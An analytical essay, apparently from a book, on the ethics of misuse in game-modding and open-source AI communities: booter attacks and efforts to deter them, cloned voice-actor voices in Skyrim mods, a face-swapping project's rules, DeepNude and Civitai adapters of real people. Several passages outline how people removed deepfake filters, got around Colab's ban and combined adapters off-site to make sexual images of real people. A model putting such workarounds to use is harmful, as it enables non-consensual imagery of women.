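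Nexus Mods also bans files that may disrupt a persistent multiplayer game, and many players make a similar distinction. The players Mia Consalvo interviewed for her book *Cheating* (2007) disagreed about what cheating meant. Some said you can only cheat another person, so nothing you do to a game you play alone is cheating.

### From cheats to attacks for hire

Some recent cheats use computer vision to find opponents on the screen and move the player's aim, without touching the game's code. The developers of Aimmy, an open-source example, describe it as an aid for people who have trouble aiming because of a disability. Some players do need such an aid, but anyone can download the program, and the people who lose to it can't tell who is using it. Developers who took this defence seriously could limit the program to games whose makers allow such aids.

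In 2021 the developer of a similar program abandoned it after the publisher Activision intervened. The developer said the technology could help people play without using their limbs, but cited its potential for harm as the reason to stop. Because Activision had objected, it is hard to know how much the decision was due to concern about harm.

A player can also beat an opponent by disconnecting him. A denial-of-service attack floods a computer or website with so much traffic that it stops responding, and websites called booters sell such attacks by subscription. Their owners prefer to call them "stressers," because the same flood can test how much traffic a customer's own server can handle. *Exploring the provision of online booter services* (Hutchings and Clayton, 2016) found a median price of $4 for a subscription of up to a month. It also describes an earlier analysis of one booter's leaked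 database, which recorded 48,000 attacks on 11,000 victims in 52 days and showed that most of the customers were gamers.

For a 2017 study of how teenagers got into this business, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) interviewed people whom police had arrested or cautioned for computer crimes. It reported that many had started on websites about game cheats or modding. Their average age was 17, and few were mainly after money. A former booter operator quoted in BBC News' *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'* spoke of being "driven by my curiosity" about cheats and modifications. Another, in Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?*, said that offending "made me popular."

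Techdirt's *UK Crime Agency's Latest Moral Panic* (2017) accused the National Crime Agency of treating modding as a gateway to crime. The agency's study, *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017), can't show that modding leads to crime. It acknowledges that it rests on relatively few interviews, and all of them were with people who had already got into trouble. Many teenage boys play and modify games, so a group of young male hackers would include plenty of modders even if modding had no effect on them. To measure the risk, someone would have to follow a group of modders and count how many turn to crime.

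The National Crime Agency was more careful five years later. Its *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) states that the vast majority of online gamers never move on to cybercrime. Of 67 young people involved in denial-of-service incidents, eight went on to more serious computer offences. The report describes a common route in which someone knocks a child out of a game, and the child learns how to do it and then does it to others for revenge or to win. Many children learn the method from online videos before they join a hacking forum.

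The report is less clear about whether these children know they are breaking the law. It says in its introduction that most offenders who use booters in games don't know, but changes this to "some" in its key findings and "a minority" in a later paragraph. This matters because a child who doesn't know the law needs no excuse for breaking it, and may stop once told.

The most destructive software to come out of the game-modding world was Mirai, which took over poorly secured devices such as internet cameras and used them to flood a target with traffic. Wired reported in 2017 that its young creators had been competing in the business of hosting servers for Minecraft, a building game. Popular Minecraft servers make money, and when one goes offline, its players tend to move to another.

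On September 30, 2016, one of Mirai's creators published its source code on HackForums, a large forum where booters also advertised. According to *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, he apparently feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. Developers normally excuse a release by arguing that the tool is already available, but he seems to have released Mirai to create that excuse. Three weeks later, an attack that used Mirai against Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic, caused outages at Twitter, PayPal, Reddit and Netflix. Three men aged 21 and 22 eventually received probation and 2,500 hours of community service each, a light sentence by American standards, because they had helped investigators. One of them later had to pay $8.6 million for attacks on Rutgers University.

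### What the operators said

In 2014 Hutchings and Clayton tried to survey everyone who ran a booter. They found 63 websites, run by perhaps 40 to 50 people, managed to send invitations to 51 of the sites, and received 13 responses. Of the ten people who described themselves, nine were between 16 and 24 and eight were students. One had come to the business from a Minecraft forum and "was trying to make money."

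Eight of the 13 operators gave network testing as their main motive, but their other answers contradict the idea that their customers wanted the service for testing too. Customers who did would give the operators a strong case, since a small company that has never tested its servers may find out how weak they are only when an extortionist attacks. But six operators estimated where the "tests" went, and on average they put 37 percent against game servers and 40 percent against individuals or organizations. One operator admitted that he marketed the service to legitimate users while selling to "kids who want to feel like they are hackers," and added that "we know where the money comes from."

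Some operators denied responsibility. "It's not for me to decide whether they are attacking something illegally," one wrote, saying he had no way to tell. But a service can make customers prove that they control a server before it sends any traffic, for example by having them place a particular file on it. This would do little harm to an honest testing business, but a booter would lose most of its customers. Another operator thought the government should ban pornography before it banned stressers.

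The operators' ratings suggest that many felt some discomfort about the attacks, since their approval fell when they were asked about particular targets. Asked how appropriate it was to sell the service to anyone who wanted it, eight operators gave an average score of 7.75 out of 10. When Hutchings and Clayton asked about attacks on particular targets, the average fell to 4.88 for game servers and for individuals, and to 4.00 for the voice-chat servers that teams use. Only one of ten thought providing stressers should be illegal, but four of the eight who answered thought using one against an individual should be.

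These numbers are very small, and the respondents chose to take part. Hutchings and Clayton warn that some may have done so to defend themselves publicly, and that the survey can't establish whether the excuses came before the offending. At least one operator began for the satisfaction of building a good stresser and put the profits into more attack servers, but by the time of the survey he "just want[ed] easy money." Hutchings and Clayton estimate that a typical site took in between $3,700 and $5,400 a month, which they call conservative.

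### What reduced the attacks

None of the operators seemed worried about the police. Over the next few years, police arrested some of them, seized their websites and warned their customers. Collier and colleagues measured how the number of attacks changed, mainly using data from decoy machines that attackers unknowingly used to bounce traffic at victims. They modelled the normal trend, including the seasonal rise in school holidays, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the level the model predicted. Five such periods matched known events.

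| Event | Estimated fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the case of vDOS, a large booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, then the biggest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Mirai sentencing and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI arrests three operators and seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

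The Mirai sentencing coincided with the largest fall in attacks, but Collier and colleagues give it little weight because other events may have disrupted the market at the same time and the effect varied widely between countries. They conclude that court cases had no consistent effect. Taking down one booter reduced attacks only briefly, while broader disruptions had longer-lasting effects. After the Webstresser operation, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who had led it.

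The owner of HackForums could have closed its booter section at any time, but did so only after an FBI agent telephoned. The closure removed the main place to advertise booters, where users had also compared services and assured one another that what they were doing was normal. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it shut in 2018, and later imitators failed.

The cheapest measure was an advertisement warning that such attacks are illegal. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA paid Google to show it to people in the UK who searched for booters. Attacks on the UK, which had been increasing, levelled off, while attacks on the United States increased faster than before. Attacks on the UK began to increase again a couple of months after the campaign ended. Collier and colleagues think the warnings put off newcomers by contradicting what booter users tell one another,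 that their attacks do little harm and are effectively legal.

This is encouraging, because the campaign put nobody in jail. But it was one campaign in one country, and nobody assigned the warnings at random. The adverts also mentioned only the law, so it is hard to tell whether they changed people's minds about the harm or frightened them. The evidence on takedowns has a different weakness, because Collier and colleagues found the drops first and then looked for events to explain them. With so many police operations in that period, a match was easier to find. They are cautious about cause and effect for similar reasons.

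Payment companies also made it harder to sell attacks. Six of Hutchings and Clayton's respondents complained of trouble with PayPal, and one changed his PayPal address every week to stay ahead of it. Collier and colleagues cite a study of vDOS which found that only 11 percent of its PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin after the service lost PayPal. Most were evidently unwilling to learn a new way to pay for attacks.

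Police also work directly with young offenders. The National Crime Agency identified nine people who had offended again among the 188 referred to it for warnings and guidance between 2017 and 2020. There was no comparison group, and many might have stopped anyway.

The DDoS-for-hire market has survived law enforcement efforts to shut it down. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied the largest operation so far, which began in December 2022 and combined seizures with online messages intended to discourage users. Police seized about 60 web addresses in two rounds, according to FastNetMon's *Cambridge study examines global law enforcement efforts against DDoS-for-hire services*, but operators typically had their services running again within 20 to 40 hours.

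### Cloned voices

Booters charged money and plainly broke the law, but the next dispute was about free mods, made by hobbyists who mostly thought of themselves as fans. Actors recorded thousands of lines for Skyrim, a fantasy game that Bethesda released in 2011. A modder can extract these recordings, upload them to a voice-cloning service such as ElevenLabs and generate new lines in the same voice. Modders used the cloned voices to give characters new dialogue. Kotaku's *The Skyrim Modding Community Has Its Own Deepfake Porn Controversy* reported in July 2023 that dozens of mods used them for sex scenes, in which the characters were nearly all women.

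The actors found out because a Skyrim modder known as Robbie posted a list of those affected. Jennifer Hale, who has voiced major roles in several games, wrote that nobody could use her voice, with AI or otherwise, without her written permission. The National Association of Voice Actors complained that its members lacked the legal means to fight back, according to PC Gamer's *Anger from voice actors as NSFW mods use AI deepfakes*. Amelia Tyler, the narrator of Baldur's Gate 3, came across a stream in which a copy of her voice was reading pornography about rape. In an interview quoted by LadyFrey (2024) in the Nexus Mods forum discussion *AI voice mods are unethical*, she called this "stealing not just my job but my identity."

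The modders had a serious defence. Hobbyists can't afford professional actors, and without AI a new character may have no voice. Modders had long spliced recorded lines into new sentences, some of them explicit, and few people had objected. In the discussion LadyFrey started, another member argued that a ban on AI voices would mean "banning a tool, not the result of using the tool," and that the site could still remove anything objectionable. A third said they would have minded if people were selling the mods, but said of free ones, "I have a lot less of a problem with that."

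Splicing is the strongest of these precedents, but some modders rejected the comparison at the time. JaySerpa, a mod author quoted in Gfinity Esports' *Skyrim's modding community is locked in an intense ethical debate*, wrote that joining two lines from the game was "quite different than training an AI network with another person's voice." Unlike splicing, cloning can produce any line, including words the actor never spoke. Modders who cited splicing to defend cloning were judging a new practice against the last one they had tolerated, as NASA's engineers did with the O-rings. Skyrim's modders, however, argued about the change in public while it was happening.

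The argument about money also doesn't address the actors' complaint. An actor may lose work to a free copy of her voice as easily as to one that is sold, and a sex scene that uses her cloned voice is no less humiliating for her when it's free.

A modder who used cloned voices in a sexual mod wrote, "I have a lot of respect for the voice actors," and promised to remove the voices if the actors asked. This left the actors to find the mod themselves before they could object. Kotaku reported that he later withdrew the voiced versions and blamed Reddit protests for the decision.

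Nexus Mods took much the same position in April 2023. Its *AI-Generated Content in Modding* allowed AI content but promised to remove a mod, where appropriate, after a credible complaint from the person affected or the rights owner. It encouraged mod authors to avoid AI tools unless they had explicit permission for everything they used, but did not require them to show it. It asked other users not to report such mods and said that anyone who misused the reporting system could face moderation.

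There is a reasonable case for this policy. A stranger doesn't know whether an actor has given permission, and some actors do license their voices. Angry users could also have flooded the moderators with reports about mods they disliked. But some modders stopped the site's AI label from appearing on their mods, and others posted no sample of the audio, so an actor might have had to install a mod to find out that it used her voice. Actors who found their voices in mods and complained were able to get the mods removed.

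Later rules mostly addressed other problems. In December 2023 Bethesda barred anything made with generative AI from its new store for paid mods, according to GamesRadar+'s *Skyrim's controversial new paid modding platform gets one thing right*. The reason was probably copyright. In 2025 new British and European laws led Nexus Mods to announce age checks and automatic detection of child sexual abuse images. Nexus Mods' *The Law and Adult Content* does not mention cloned voices. The site's founder, who had sold it by then, told users that he had "big misgivings" about how the law was being enforced. He said he would have obeyed it too, because a fine could reach £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

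In July 2026 Nexus Mods replaced its single AI label with three, for AI-generated content, AI-made promotional images and limited AI assistance. Modders who hide their use of AI now risk punishment, and users can report a mod with the wrong label, according to PC Gamer's *Nexus Mods finally tightens the screws on AI*. Nexus Mods made the change in response to users who wanted to filter what they saw. Accurate labels will make it easier for an actor to search for mods that use her voice, but they do not show whether she consented.

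### Members and outsiders

Modders appear to protect one another more firmly than they protect actors, at least in the written rules. Nexus Mods tells people to assume they must ask before reusing a modder's work if she hasn't said whether they may, but a mod that clones an actor's voice can stay up until she complains if she hasn't said whether she allows it.

The same guidelines weaken this contrast, since they also forbid using a company's copyrighted material without permission and ban malware, harassment and any sexualization of child characters. In 2023 the site also removed bigoted mods for the game Starfield without waiting for a court or a rights holder. "Hosting this mod was not for us," it told 404 Media, in *Nexus Mods Says Good Riddance to Bigoted Starfield Mods*. No published figures show how many complaints of each kind the site receives or how quickly it acts, so the evidence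 concerns its rules more than its enforcement.

Still, when someone steals a modder's work, she is likely to notice because she uses the site, and her friends there will take her side. She can also stop contributing, which would hurt the site. The actors weren't members and had no contributions to withhold, though Nexus Mods did worry about its reputation with them. It wrote that refusing reasonable requests might "sour the opinion of modding in the eyes of industry professionals."

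Modders' ideas of wrongdoing also came from their own quarrels, which were mostly about plagiarism and people profiting from free work. By those standards, someone who credits the actor and releases a cloned voice for free has done nothing wrong. Robbie told PC Gamer that the community had failed to police itself when it had the chance, and that it had "cheered it on for the sake of our own amusement." He had reported the mods to Nexus Mods without success, but the site began removing them after he told the actors, whose complaints it had promised to accept.

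## An open-source face-swapping project and its rules

In late 2017 a Reddit user calling himself "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which he had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. He also shared his machine-learning technique so that others could do the same. "Deepfake" now means any AI-made or AI-altered media that shows an identifiable real person doing or saying something they did not. According to VICE's *The Toxic Online Culture of AI Assisted Porn*, members of his forum soon began making videos of high school girlfriends and other private citizens without their knowledge.

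Reddit closed the forum in February 2018. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) reports that MrDeepFakes, a site for pornographic deepfakes with a discussion forum, opened eight days later. The code was still on GitHub, where programmers had copied the original algorithm and were improving it. IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reports that most of the world's amateur deepfakes were made with code from eight GitHub repositories.

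Rachel Winter and Anastasia Salter studied how Reddit and GitHub handled face-swapping projects. Gorwa and Veale (2024) report in *Moderating model marketplaces* that Winter and Salter noticed some contributors to an early face-swapping repository had created anonymous accounts to work on it. Programmers on GitHub normally want credit for popular code, so these contributors probably expected the project to embarrass them. GitHub left the repository up, but in 2018 it apparently began requiring people to log in before downloading the code, a restriction it lifted the next year.

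### Eleven interviews

Winter and Salter also urged researchers to study the programmers behind deepfakes, not just the videos. Widder, Nafus and colleagues did this in *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), a study of an unnamed volunteer project. The project's first leader had copied the Reddit algorithm to GitHub, and later leaders had rewritten the program. The researchers chose the project because its developers had taken a public stand on ethics and were unusually willing to discuss it. They also wanted an extreme case, in which developers could hardly avoid thinking about harm.

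Widder interviewed eleven members, most for about an hour. They included programmers, moderators, hobbyists and people who made deepfakes professionally, and they had typically spent two years with the project. He also watched discussions on GitHub and in the project's chat room, where more than 500 users were often online at once.

All eleven were men, while most people shown in deepfakes are women who didn't consent. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), cited by Widder and colleagues, found that 96 percent of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, nearly all of it depicting female celebrities. That figure covers videos made with every tool, so it doesn't show what this project's users were making.

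Widder and colleagues warn that what people say in interviews may not explain what they do, and that open-source communities differ too much for one to represent the rest. Recruitment probably also biased the sample, because a project leader posted the invitation and anyone who used the program for pornography risked a ban by admitting it. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how respected members justified the project than of how people used it.

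### Why members thought they could do so little

Many members first pointed to the licence. The project uses the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who publishes a modified version to use the same terms and guarantees Freedom 0, the freedom to run the program for any purpose. "We can't do anything about that," one leader said of this freedom. Another member said of the licence, "There is no takesies-backsies." Legally he was close to right, because changing the licence would require the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous.

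But the current leaders had chosen this licence when they rewrote the program. Widder and colleagues observe that one leader who lamented his lack of control had helped choose it but didn't mention this. The licence also lets developers build a filter into the version they publish, though other people can remove it from their own copies. When Widder asked a moderator whether anyone had considered giving up open source, the moderator replied that this would "kill the project," because it would lose free help and ideas. That may be a good reason to keep the licence, but the law didn't prevent the project from giving up open source.

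The leaders had discussed a filter to recognize pornographic images and a watermark to identify a video as fake. Many members saw no point in either, since anyone who could read the code could delete them. One member, who was less sure, said that people who want to make such pornography mostly "just want the end result," and that a restriction "would stop a lot of people already," though it would not stop very good programmers. Widder agrees, and calls such a restriction a "speed bump" in *Episode 4*, a podcast interview from the Open Source Initiative.

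Later evidence suggests that filters work less well than that. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined nine forks of a one-click face-swapping program that came with a filter, and found that seven bypassed it. Once one skilled person removes a filter, anyone who hears about the fork can download it, including people who can't program.

Google had more success with a restriction on its own computers. In May 2022 it banned people from using Colab, its free computing service, to train deepfake models. Members of MrDeepFakes found ways around the ban almost immediately, and one promised that his fix took at most 30 minutes and no coding skill. Yet users were still reporting interruptions two years later. Han and colleagues judge from such posts that bans by major platforms make deepfakes significantly harder to produce and may deter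 less capable users. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it doesn't include anyone who gave up without posting about it.

Members also argued that deepfakes would spread whatever the project did. "This genie's out of the bottle," one said. A leader who thought someone had probably used the software to try to influence an election said that person would otherwise have used another app. This already-available argument was fairly strong in the project's case because several competing programs existed.

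Even so, some members conceded that stopping work would "delay" the technology, which would help anyone who would have been a target in the meantime. Widder adds that open-source projects are usually short of labour, so losing a skilled volunteer does slow them down. The argument that a propagandist could easily have switched to a competitor also applies to a satirist or a student, which would mean the volunteers' work made little difference to anyone. The members plainly didn't believe that. One leader said he aimed to take an "impenetrable area of computer science" and open it to ordinary people.

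Other members said the program was a neutral tool. One compared it to paint and canvas, and argued that "you can't blame the paint manufacturer" for an offensive picture. Several compared it to Photoshop, which people had long used to put one person's face on another's body. These comparisons are partly persuasive, since few people blame Photoshop's developers for every faked photograph. But one of the men who made the comparison added that face-swapping was more powerful and had "a greater potential to harm people."

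The member who thought a filter would deter people had also given up strict neutrality, because he accepted that the program's design affects what people do with it. Widder made the same point on the podcast with guns and Frisbees. Someone can throw a gun like a Frisbee, or conceivably kill a person with a Frisbee, but each object makes one of these uses much easier than the other. A developer who accepts this can still blame the user for a particular video, but he can't say that his own choices had no effect on how many such videos exist.

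The belief that wider access is good mattered most to these men morally. One found it "quite thrilling" that "the everyman" could produce work that might rival a professional studio's. Programmers founded the free-software movement on a similar wish to take technology out of the hands of a few, and Widder and colleagues treat this wish as a real ethical commitment. They also point out that "everyman" was probably more literal than the speaker intended, since mostly men made and used these programs.

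Some members felt reassured for the opposite reason, that good deepfakes were hard to make. A minor contributor guessed that the leaders kept the program difficult "on purpose to weed out the people" with bad intentions and little technical knowledge. But a leader had told Widder he was trying to make the program as accessible as possible. Deepfakes also became easier to make. In 2023 Han and colleagues found forum members sharing 17 programs designed to work with few pictures of the target, and the makers of some claimed one photograph was enough.

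Finally, several members argued that more deepfakes would protect the public. One leader called this "inoculation," which he explained as "teaching people not to just blindly believe what they see." The argument is plausible for political fakes, since people who know about Photoshop do question photographs. But inoculation could also lead people to doubt genuine footage, and one participant feared a future in which nobody could trust video evidence.

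The argument doesn't apply to most of the harm. Han and colleagues note that people who watch pornographic deepfakes often know they are fake and don't care, and that the trauma, lost income and damaged reputations of the people depicted don't depend on how realistic the video is. Making viewers more sceptical therefore doesn't help the people depicted. The same objection applies to members who told Widder that deepfakes were still too crude to raise ethical problems.

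### The rules and where they came from

The project's GitHub page carried a prominent statement that the software was for ethical uses, such as satire, art and learning about AI, and not for changing faces without consent or with the intent of hiding its use. Even discussing sexual content on the chat server meant an immediate ban. Leaders refused technical help to anyone making pornography and sometimes banned people who asked for such help, often after conferring in private.

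The ban covered consensual pornography too. One leader said he had no objection to pornography as such, but he couldn't tell a man making a video of his willing wife from one who had secretly filmed a neighbour's 12-year-old daughter. He wasn't going to spend his time looking for a "gray area." A blanket rule made sense for volunteers, who couldn't investigate each request. One member disagreed with the reason for the ban and thought it acceptable to make pornography of a person without consent as long as nobody else ever saw it.

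Refusing help suited the members' principles because it restricted only their own labour. Anyone could still run the program, though volunteers had no obligation to teach them how. The program was also hard to set up, which made advice valuable. "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you," one leader said, though he recognized that people making pornography were "not going to tell us."

One leader remembered the statement as a spontaneous agreement: "We just all happened to be in the same place." Another said it was a response to pressure. News reports had associated the project with pornography, and Google had dropped it from its search results. GitHub had put it behind a login wall, and some members had lost their Discord accounts. That leader worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussions. He also adopted a code of conduct, partly because GitHub required one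 before it would remove the login wall.

Both accounts may be true, since people can hold a view for some time before they have a reason to write it down. But the pressure helps explain what the rules covered. The leaders cleaned up the project's web pages and discussions, which Google and GitHub could see, but no company was checking what users did with the program at home. One leader said he wouldn't "feel particularly bad" if someone used it in a way he disagreed with, but that it would bother him if the resulting video went viral with the project's name attached.

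The leaders thought GitHub had treated them unfairly. They pointed to a rival project whose page sent users to a pornographic site for technical support, apparently without penalty. Developers have little reason to have rules if a platform punishes a project that is trying to improve and ignores its competitor. GitHub did not disable the repository of the tool most popular on MrDeepFakes, for violating its terms of service, until August 2024.

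It is unclear whether refusing help reduced the amount of pornography. Widder and colleagues write that the project's efforts were "having clear effects," but their evidence is mostly that users believed the developers were doing what they could. Han and colleagues say that denying technical support "is not a viable intervention." On the MrDeepFakes forum, four out of five questions got a reply, half of those within about three and a half hours. One member there recommended a tool whose developer had "no issues with NSFW" over another whose team would not acknowledge such uses.

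This shows that a determined person could get help elsewhere, but not how many people gave up after a refusal. The refusals may also have done some good that neither group measured. Timmerman and colleagues sampled 30 deepfake tutorials on YouTube and found that 17 linked to tools by one developer, whose GitHub pages directed users to MrDeepFakes. Someone learning the technique for film effects could easily end up asking for advice on a site where 98.5 percent of requests for videos and images were for pornography. Timmerman and colleagues recommend well-regulated places to learn, and the project's forums came close to being one.

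Reddit's ban had similarly mixed results. From 2020 to August 2021, the MrDeepFakes forum averaged about 725 posts a month, less than a tenth of the Reddit forum's peak. But paid requests rose from roughly seven a month on Reddit to 70 on MrDeepFakes in August 2021. Timmerman and colleagues warn that by removing technical discussion and pornography together, Reddit pushed both onto a site dedicated to the pornography. It's impossible to tell from this evidence what would have happened without the ban, because the Reddit forum lasted only about two months, at the height of the publicity. Han and colleagues report that by November 2023 MrDeepFakes hosted 43,000 videos with more than 1.5 billion views.

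### The developer and the crash reports

When the program failed, it could produce a crash report that helped developers find the bug. One leader told Widder that these reports sometimes showed him that a user had been making pornography. "I try not to read what those are," he said, because they weren't important for what he was doing. He acknowledged that "you could argue that I should ban people" as soon as he saw such a report. But he wanted to improve the software, the reports helped, and he couldn't stop people from using the software in ways he disagreed with.

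NASA's engineers inspected the damaged O-rings and argued about how much burning was tolerable, whereas this developer looked away from evidence of something his project's own rules condemned. Nothing in the interviews suggests that the project's leaders had once acted on such reports and gradually stopped, which would still make this a case of a slipping standard. The project seems to have enforced its rule against people who asked for help, but never against people whose reports showed they were breaking it.

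There is a reasonable defence of what he did. Banning someone from the chat room wouldn't remove the program from their computer. If users learned that developers were searching crash reports for misconduct, they might stop sending them, and everyone's software would be worse. Some members thought it was wrong to intrude on users' machines. A crash report also might not show whether the people in a video had consented.

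But he gave only part of this defence, and it doesn't explain why he tried not to read the details. Someone weighing better software against harm to women would want to know how much harm there was. He could have counted the pornographic cases without identifying or banning anybody. If they made up two percent of the reports, the count would have supported the project's view of itself. If they made up 80 percent, the leaders would have had to reconsider the filter. Few open-source developers get such evidence about how people use their work.

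He therefore seems to have been making an excuse more than a reasoned trade-off. "I can't stop people" is a denial of responsibility in Sykes and Matza's sense, and not reading the details kept the people in the videos abstract to him. He admitted to a stranger that someone could fault him for it, which suggests that he still accepted the standard he was failing to meet. This judgement rests on a few sentences from one interview, and a longer conversation might have brought out better reasons.

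### Harm from how software is built and how people use it

Widder and colleagues use the project to distinguish two sources of harm. The first, implementation harm, comes from the code, the algorithm or the data, and developers can fix it without changing what the software is for. The second, use harm, comes from what someone does with software that works as intended, so fixing bugs won't remove it.

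Openness helps protect users from malicious code. One member recalled a closed-source face-swapping app whose maker had hidden a program in it that used customers' computers to generate cryptocurrency for him. In an open project, other people can read the code, find a program like this and see who added it. Open-source developers have good reason to be proud of this, and it may be why many of them see openness as a general safeguard.

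The same openness also lets harm from use spread. Anyone can take the finished program without having to build it, and nobody can see what they do with it. A video can't be traced to the user who made it, even though a line of code can be traced to its author. A company that runs face-swapping on its own servers has more control because it can scan the pictures people upload and refuse some of them. Widder and colleagues think that much writing on AI ethics assumes this kind of control and has little to offer developers who lack it.

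The paper describes the two kinds of harm as ends of a continuum, because design affects use. For example, a filter is a change to the code that makes one use harder. Crash reports gave the project limited information about how people used its software, but one of its leaders preferred not to look. Lack of information therefore only partly explains why developers fail to act on use harm.

### Ehmke's criticism and the developers' reply

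Coraline Ada Ehmke, who wrote the Hippocratic License, built a talk around these interviews. In *Four Reasons Not to Care About Ethics in Open Source*, she groups the developers' arguments under Freedom 0, openness, the claim that technology is just a hammer, and inevitability. She asks whether these arguments are true or "comforting fictions that separate us from the real-world impact of our work."

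Ehmke had already argued that Freedom 0 belongs to an older dispute. University of Colorado Boulder's *Coraline Ada Ehmke, Ethical Open Source* describes a 2021 workshop in which she told how Richard Stallman, the founder of the free-software movement, tried to get a printer driver in the early 1980s. Proprietary software was the main ethical issue for activists then, but Ehmke said developers like her now want to keep other people from using their work to violate human rights.

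That is a good criticism of Freedom 0 as a complete ethics for programmers. The charge that the members relied on comforting fictions is weaker, because an argument can be both comforting and correct. The members were right that competing programs existed and that skilled users could remove a filter.

One leader gave their best reply. He said users who ran into a filter would copy the code and delete the filter, and then "everyone would start using the fork." The fork would have no ethical guidelines or moderators, so the project would have driven people away from the only community that discouraged abuse, which he compared to shooting yourself in the foot. In this argument, unlike in the paint comparison, he accepted that developers are responsible for the consequences of what they release, but predicted that a restriction would make those consequences worse.

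The forks that Han and colleagues found support the first half of the leader's prediction, but the second half is more doubtful. A working filter gives a satirist or a film student little reason to leave, so the users most likely to move are those who want pornography. The project had hardly any influence over them anyway, because it banned the ones who asked for help and the rest kept quiet. A filter that also blocked innocent work might have driven away good members, but nobody tried one and counted how many left. Widder and colleagues list the durability of such restrictions as a topic for research.

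The leader's argument that people could get around a filter by using a fork would also count against the project's own policy, since people who couldn't get help from its volunteers could go to a forum with no ethical rules. The leaders still refused to help them because they didn't want to take part and thought some discouragement was better than none, which are reasons they could also have given for adding a filter.

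### DeepNude

DeepNude, a 2019 app, was a harder case for the inevitability argument. It turned photographs of clothed women into nude images, and it worked only on images of women. Its creator withdrew it in late June after a backlash from the press and the public. Copies soon appeared on GitHub, which removed several, according to Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude*.

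The face-swapping project could point to uses in satire and film effects, while DeepNude only made fake nude images of women who hadn't agreed to it. Its creator couldn't plausibly compare it to a general-purpose material like paint. GitHub's different treatment of the two is therefore defensible, although Gorwa and Veale think its rules at the time didn't clearly distinguish pornographic content from a program that can generate it.

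The copying supports the face-swapping developers' claim that nobody can take back software once it is released. Gorwa and Veale found several versions still on GitHub in the autumn of 2023, more than four years after the creator gave up. The campaign group NCOSE (2024) complained in a letter to Microsoft, GitHub's owner, that the number of "nudification" repositories had risen by 20 percent since May 2023, though the number of repositories is weak evidence of how many people use them.

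But the reverse-engineered model on GitHub lacked the original app's simple interface, so for a while it was less useful to people who couldn't program. The creator's withdrawal may have stopped some of them, at least until somebody built a new interface. It came too late to stop other programmers, who could take the app apart once he had released it and had no reason to care that he had changed his mind.

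## Civitai and the trade in image models of real people

Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It produces a new picture from only a written description, whereas a face-swapping program needs a video to start from. The model was open-weight, so people could run it at home. Programmers soon wrote graphical interfaces for it, and people who couldn't code began using it too.

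A general image model contains little information about most individual people or minor comic-book characters. Users can supply what is missing with an adapter, a small add-on file that steers the model towards a particular person, style or subject. An adapter does nothing without a model, but users can easily share it and combine it with other adapters. For example, one hobbyist can publish an adapter for Chinese painting, and thousands of strangers can then use it.

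Civitai, a US website that opened in November 2022 and raised more than $5 million from investors, became the main place to share these files. Two years after opening, it had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) examined more than 230,000 models from the site and found that 33,804 adapters, roughly 15 percent, reproduced an identifiable person. Most of the models had nothing to do with real people. Half carried the tag "character" and about a third the tag "anime."

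Civitai always banned sexual images of real people, but until May 2025 it allowed adapters of real people and adapters for particular sex acts. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* gives a first-hand account of users downloading one of each, combining them on their own computers and posting the results on Telegram and pornographic sites. Both adapters complied with Civitai's rules, and users made the banned images off the site, where Civitai couldn't see them.

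### Tips, rankings and paid requests

Some early face-swapping programmers hid their names, but Civitai ranked the makers of celebrity models on a public leaderboard. Its users can tip one another in Buzz, a virtual currency that costs a dollar per thousand, and vote for models they want the site to feature in its image generators.

In late 2023 Civitai added "bounties." Users describe a picture or model they want, offer Buzz for it and reward the best entries. 404 Media reported in *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* that many of the first requests were for celebrities and influencers, almost all women, and that at least one was for a private person with no significant presence online. About six in ten of the bounties that Ghosh and colleagues later collected were for adapters rather than pictures, and an adapter can keep producing pictures long after the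 requester has paid for it.

Wagner and Cetinic argue that these rewards push contributors towards sensational material. Status may have that effect, but the known payments are small. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips for celebrity models, worth about $1,500, or around four cents per model. Bounties averaged $6.00 for adult material and $5.30 for other material, though some requesters also paid people unofficially.

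Four cents seems too little to explain why one user uploaded 975 celebrity models. Almost half of the 2,804 people who uploaded such models shared only one. Prestige or enjoyment of the hobby seems a likelier motive than profit, but the researchers counted files and didn't interview the people who made them.

### A licence that forbids harmful uses

Stable Diffusion's makers had tried to prevent abuse through the model's licence. The original licence, the CreativeML Open RAIL-M (RAIL stands for "responsible AI licence"), lets anyone use, alter and sell the model, but forbids uses including exploiting minors and defaming or harassing people. Anyone who passes on the model or an altered version must pass on the same prohibitions. A licence that restricts what people do with a model in this way is called a behavioural-use licence.

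There is a good case for behavioural-use licences. Without one, a developer who fears abuse would have to keep the model private or give up any say over it. The licence lets students and small companies use the model while the developer keeps legal grounds to act against abusers. A user who deletes the filter from his own copy is still bound by the licence. Newcomers can also learn from it what the model's makers consider wrong, which some of them may have heard nowhere else. Ehmke's Hippocratic License rests on similar reasoning, and defenders of Freedom 0 raise the same objection to it.

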